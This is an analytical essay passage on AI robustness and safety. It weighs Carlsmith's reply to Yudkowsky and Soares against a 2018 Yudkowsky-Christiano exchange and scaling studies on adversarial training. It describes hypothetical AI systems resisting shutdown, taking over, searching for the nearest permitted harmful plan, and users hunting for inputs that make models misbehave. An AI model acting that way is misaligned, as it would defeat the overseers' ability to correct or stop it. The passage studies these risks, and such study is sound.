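Safety may not require good behaviour on every possible input. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay, points out that image models are useful despite their adversarial examples. They need to classify enough of the images they encounter correctly, including some unlike those in training. He argues that an AI system likewise has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue, for example by resisting a shutdown.

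Carlsmith is answering a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On his account, the book argues that current methods give AI systems strange motives, and that a superintelligent system with such motives would take over and create a world people would find almost worthless. He accepts that this could follow for a system that pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard, because even a small flaw in its values could then be disastrous. But he wants developers to aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions.

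A system that refuses certain actions can tolerate more error than one that pursues an outcome. A system that maximises a flawed score searches for outcomes that the score overrates. A system that checks each action for resistance to shutdown has to judge only that correctly when the occasion arises. It doesn't need a perfect account of a good future, and its reasons for refusing needn't resemble a human's.

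How reliable a system must be depends on how many dangerous inputs it meets. Suppose it behaves safely on 99.99% of them, and its failures are independent. If it meets 100, the chance of at least one failure is about 1%. If it meets 10,000, the chance is about 63%. Carlsmith would also restrict what systems can do, so that fewer inputs are dangerous.

The calculation assumes that inputs arrive by chance. They don't if users are looking for prompts that make the system misbehave, and a system with many users is likely to have some who are. A system with such users will receive the worst input they can find.

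The system's own planning can have the same effect. Carlsmith acknowledges that when an action is forbidden, a system with a long-term aim may look for the nearest permitted alternative, which could be almost as bad. The rule then has to catch every harmful plan the system finds, including plans that the system's search favours because the rule wrongly permits them. The more plans the system considers, the more reliable the rule has to be.

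Carlsmith is right that a system can be safe enough and still have adversarial examples, but this is little help when something is searching for them. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on a system to refuse chances to seize power when it is smarter than people and has strange motives. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this could work, but he wants to move on quickly from any period in which people have to rely on it.

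### The predictions of 2018

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Later theorems and experiments support Christiano's guess that robustness takes more capacity and data, but it remains open whether adversarial training works with enough of both. Nobody has refuted Yudkowsky's view that computing power alone won't remove the flaws, though the projected computing needs for image classifiers apply only to the current training method. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would have a competitive training method without such flaws by the time people tried to build general AI with machine learning. He has been right so far, since perturbed pictures still mislead leading assistants in 2026.

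Christiano didn't say how much capacity and data would be enough, so a network's failure at any given size doesn't refute him. Yudkowsky spoke of flaws that a "powerful intelligence" could find, so a network that withstood every human attack wouldn't refute him either.

Results from language models don't settle whether knowledge is sturdier than values. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested several families of models on classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust, which counts against the idea that scale alone will make models robust. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to improve but more computation. Attacks also became steadily more successful with more computation, whether or not the model had adversarial training.

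*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also compared how quickly attack and defence improve with more computation. Attack improved faster for every model in the study, but the paper suggests that larger models with adversarial training might give defenders the advantage in the long run. Yudkowsky could cite the measurements, and Christiano could cite the extrapolation. The measurements deserve more weight because the extrapolation depends on trends continuing beyond the models studied.

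Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky relied on other methods as well as adversarial training for pictures. He expected developers to keep training a system on the unusual inputs that its own search produces, so that it would be prepared for them. He thought the hard case was a rare failure that disables the means of correcting it. To prevent that, he hoped for systems that stay well away from anything irreversible, which is easier than matching human judgement exactly. Image benchmarks barely test whether this would work, because they require the correct label for every picture and don't let the network decline to answer.

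*Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans towards Christiano's view, though it warns that its author isn't an expert. Its main reason is the experiment in which perturbations made on robust networks also changed what people saw. If networks can come that close to human perception, better methods might remove the remaining flaws. But the best robust networks still fail on many pictures within the usual limits on perturbation size, and the failures that networks share with people suggest that human judgement, which supplies the standard for training, also has weak points.

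A commenter on the essay raises a more basic problem with extending adversarial training from pictures to plans. Adversarial training needs a defined set of permitted attacks and a correct label for each altered input. For pictures, researchers get both by assuming that a small enough change doesn't change the label. That assumption fails for plans, since deleting "not" from a contract can reverse who owes the money. If the attacker is a superintelligent system looking for the best possible future, the permitted attacks may have to include anything it could bring about. Developers would then have to ask people to judge the altered plans, which is slow and expensive, and a strong search might find plans that people misjudge too.
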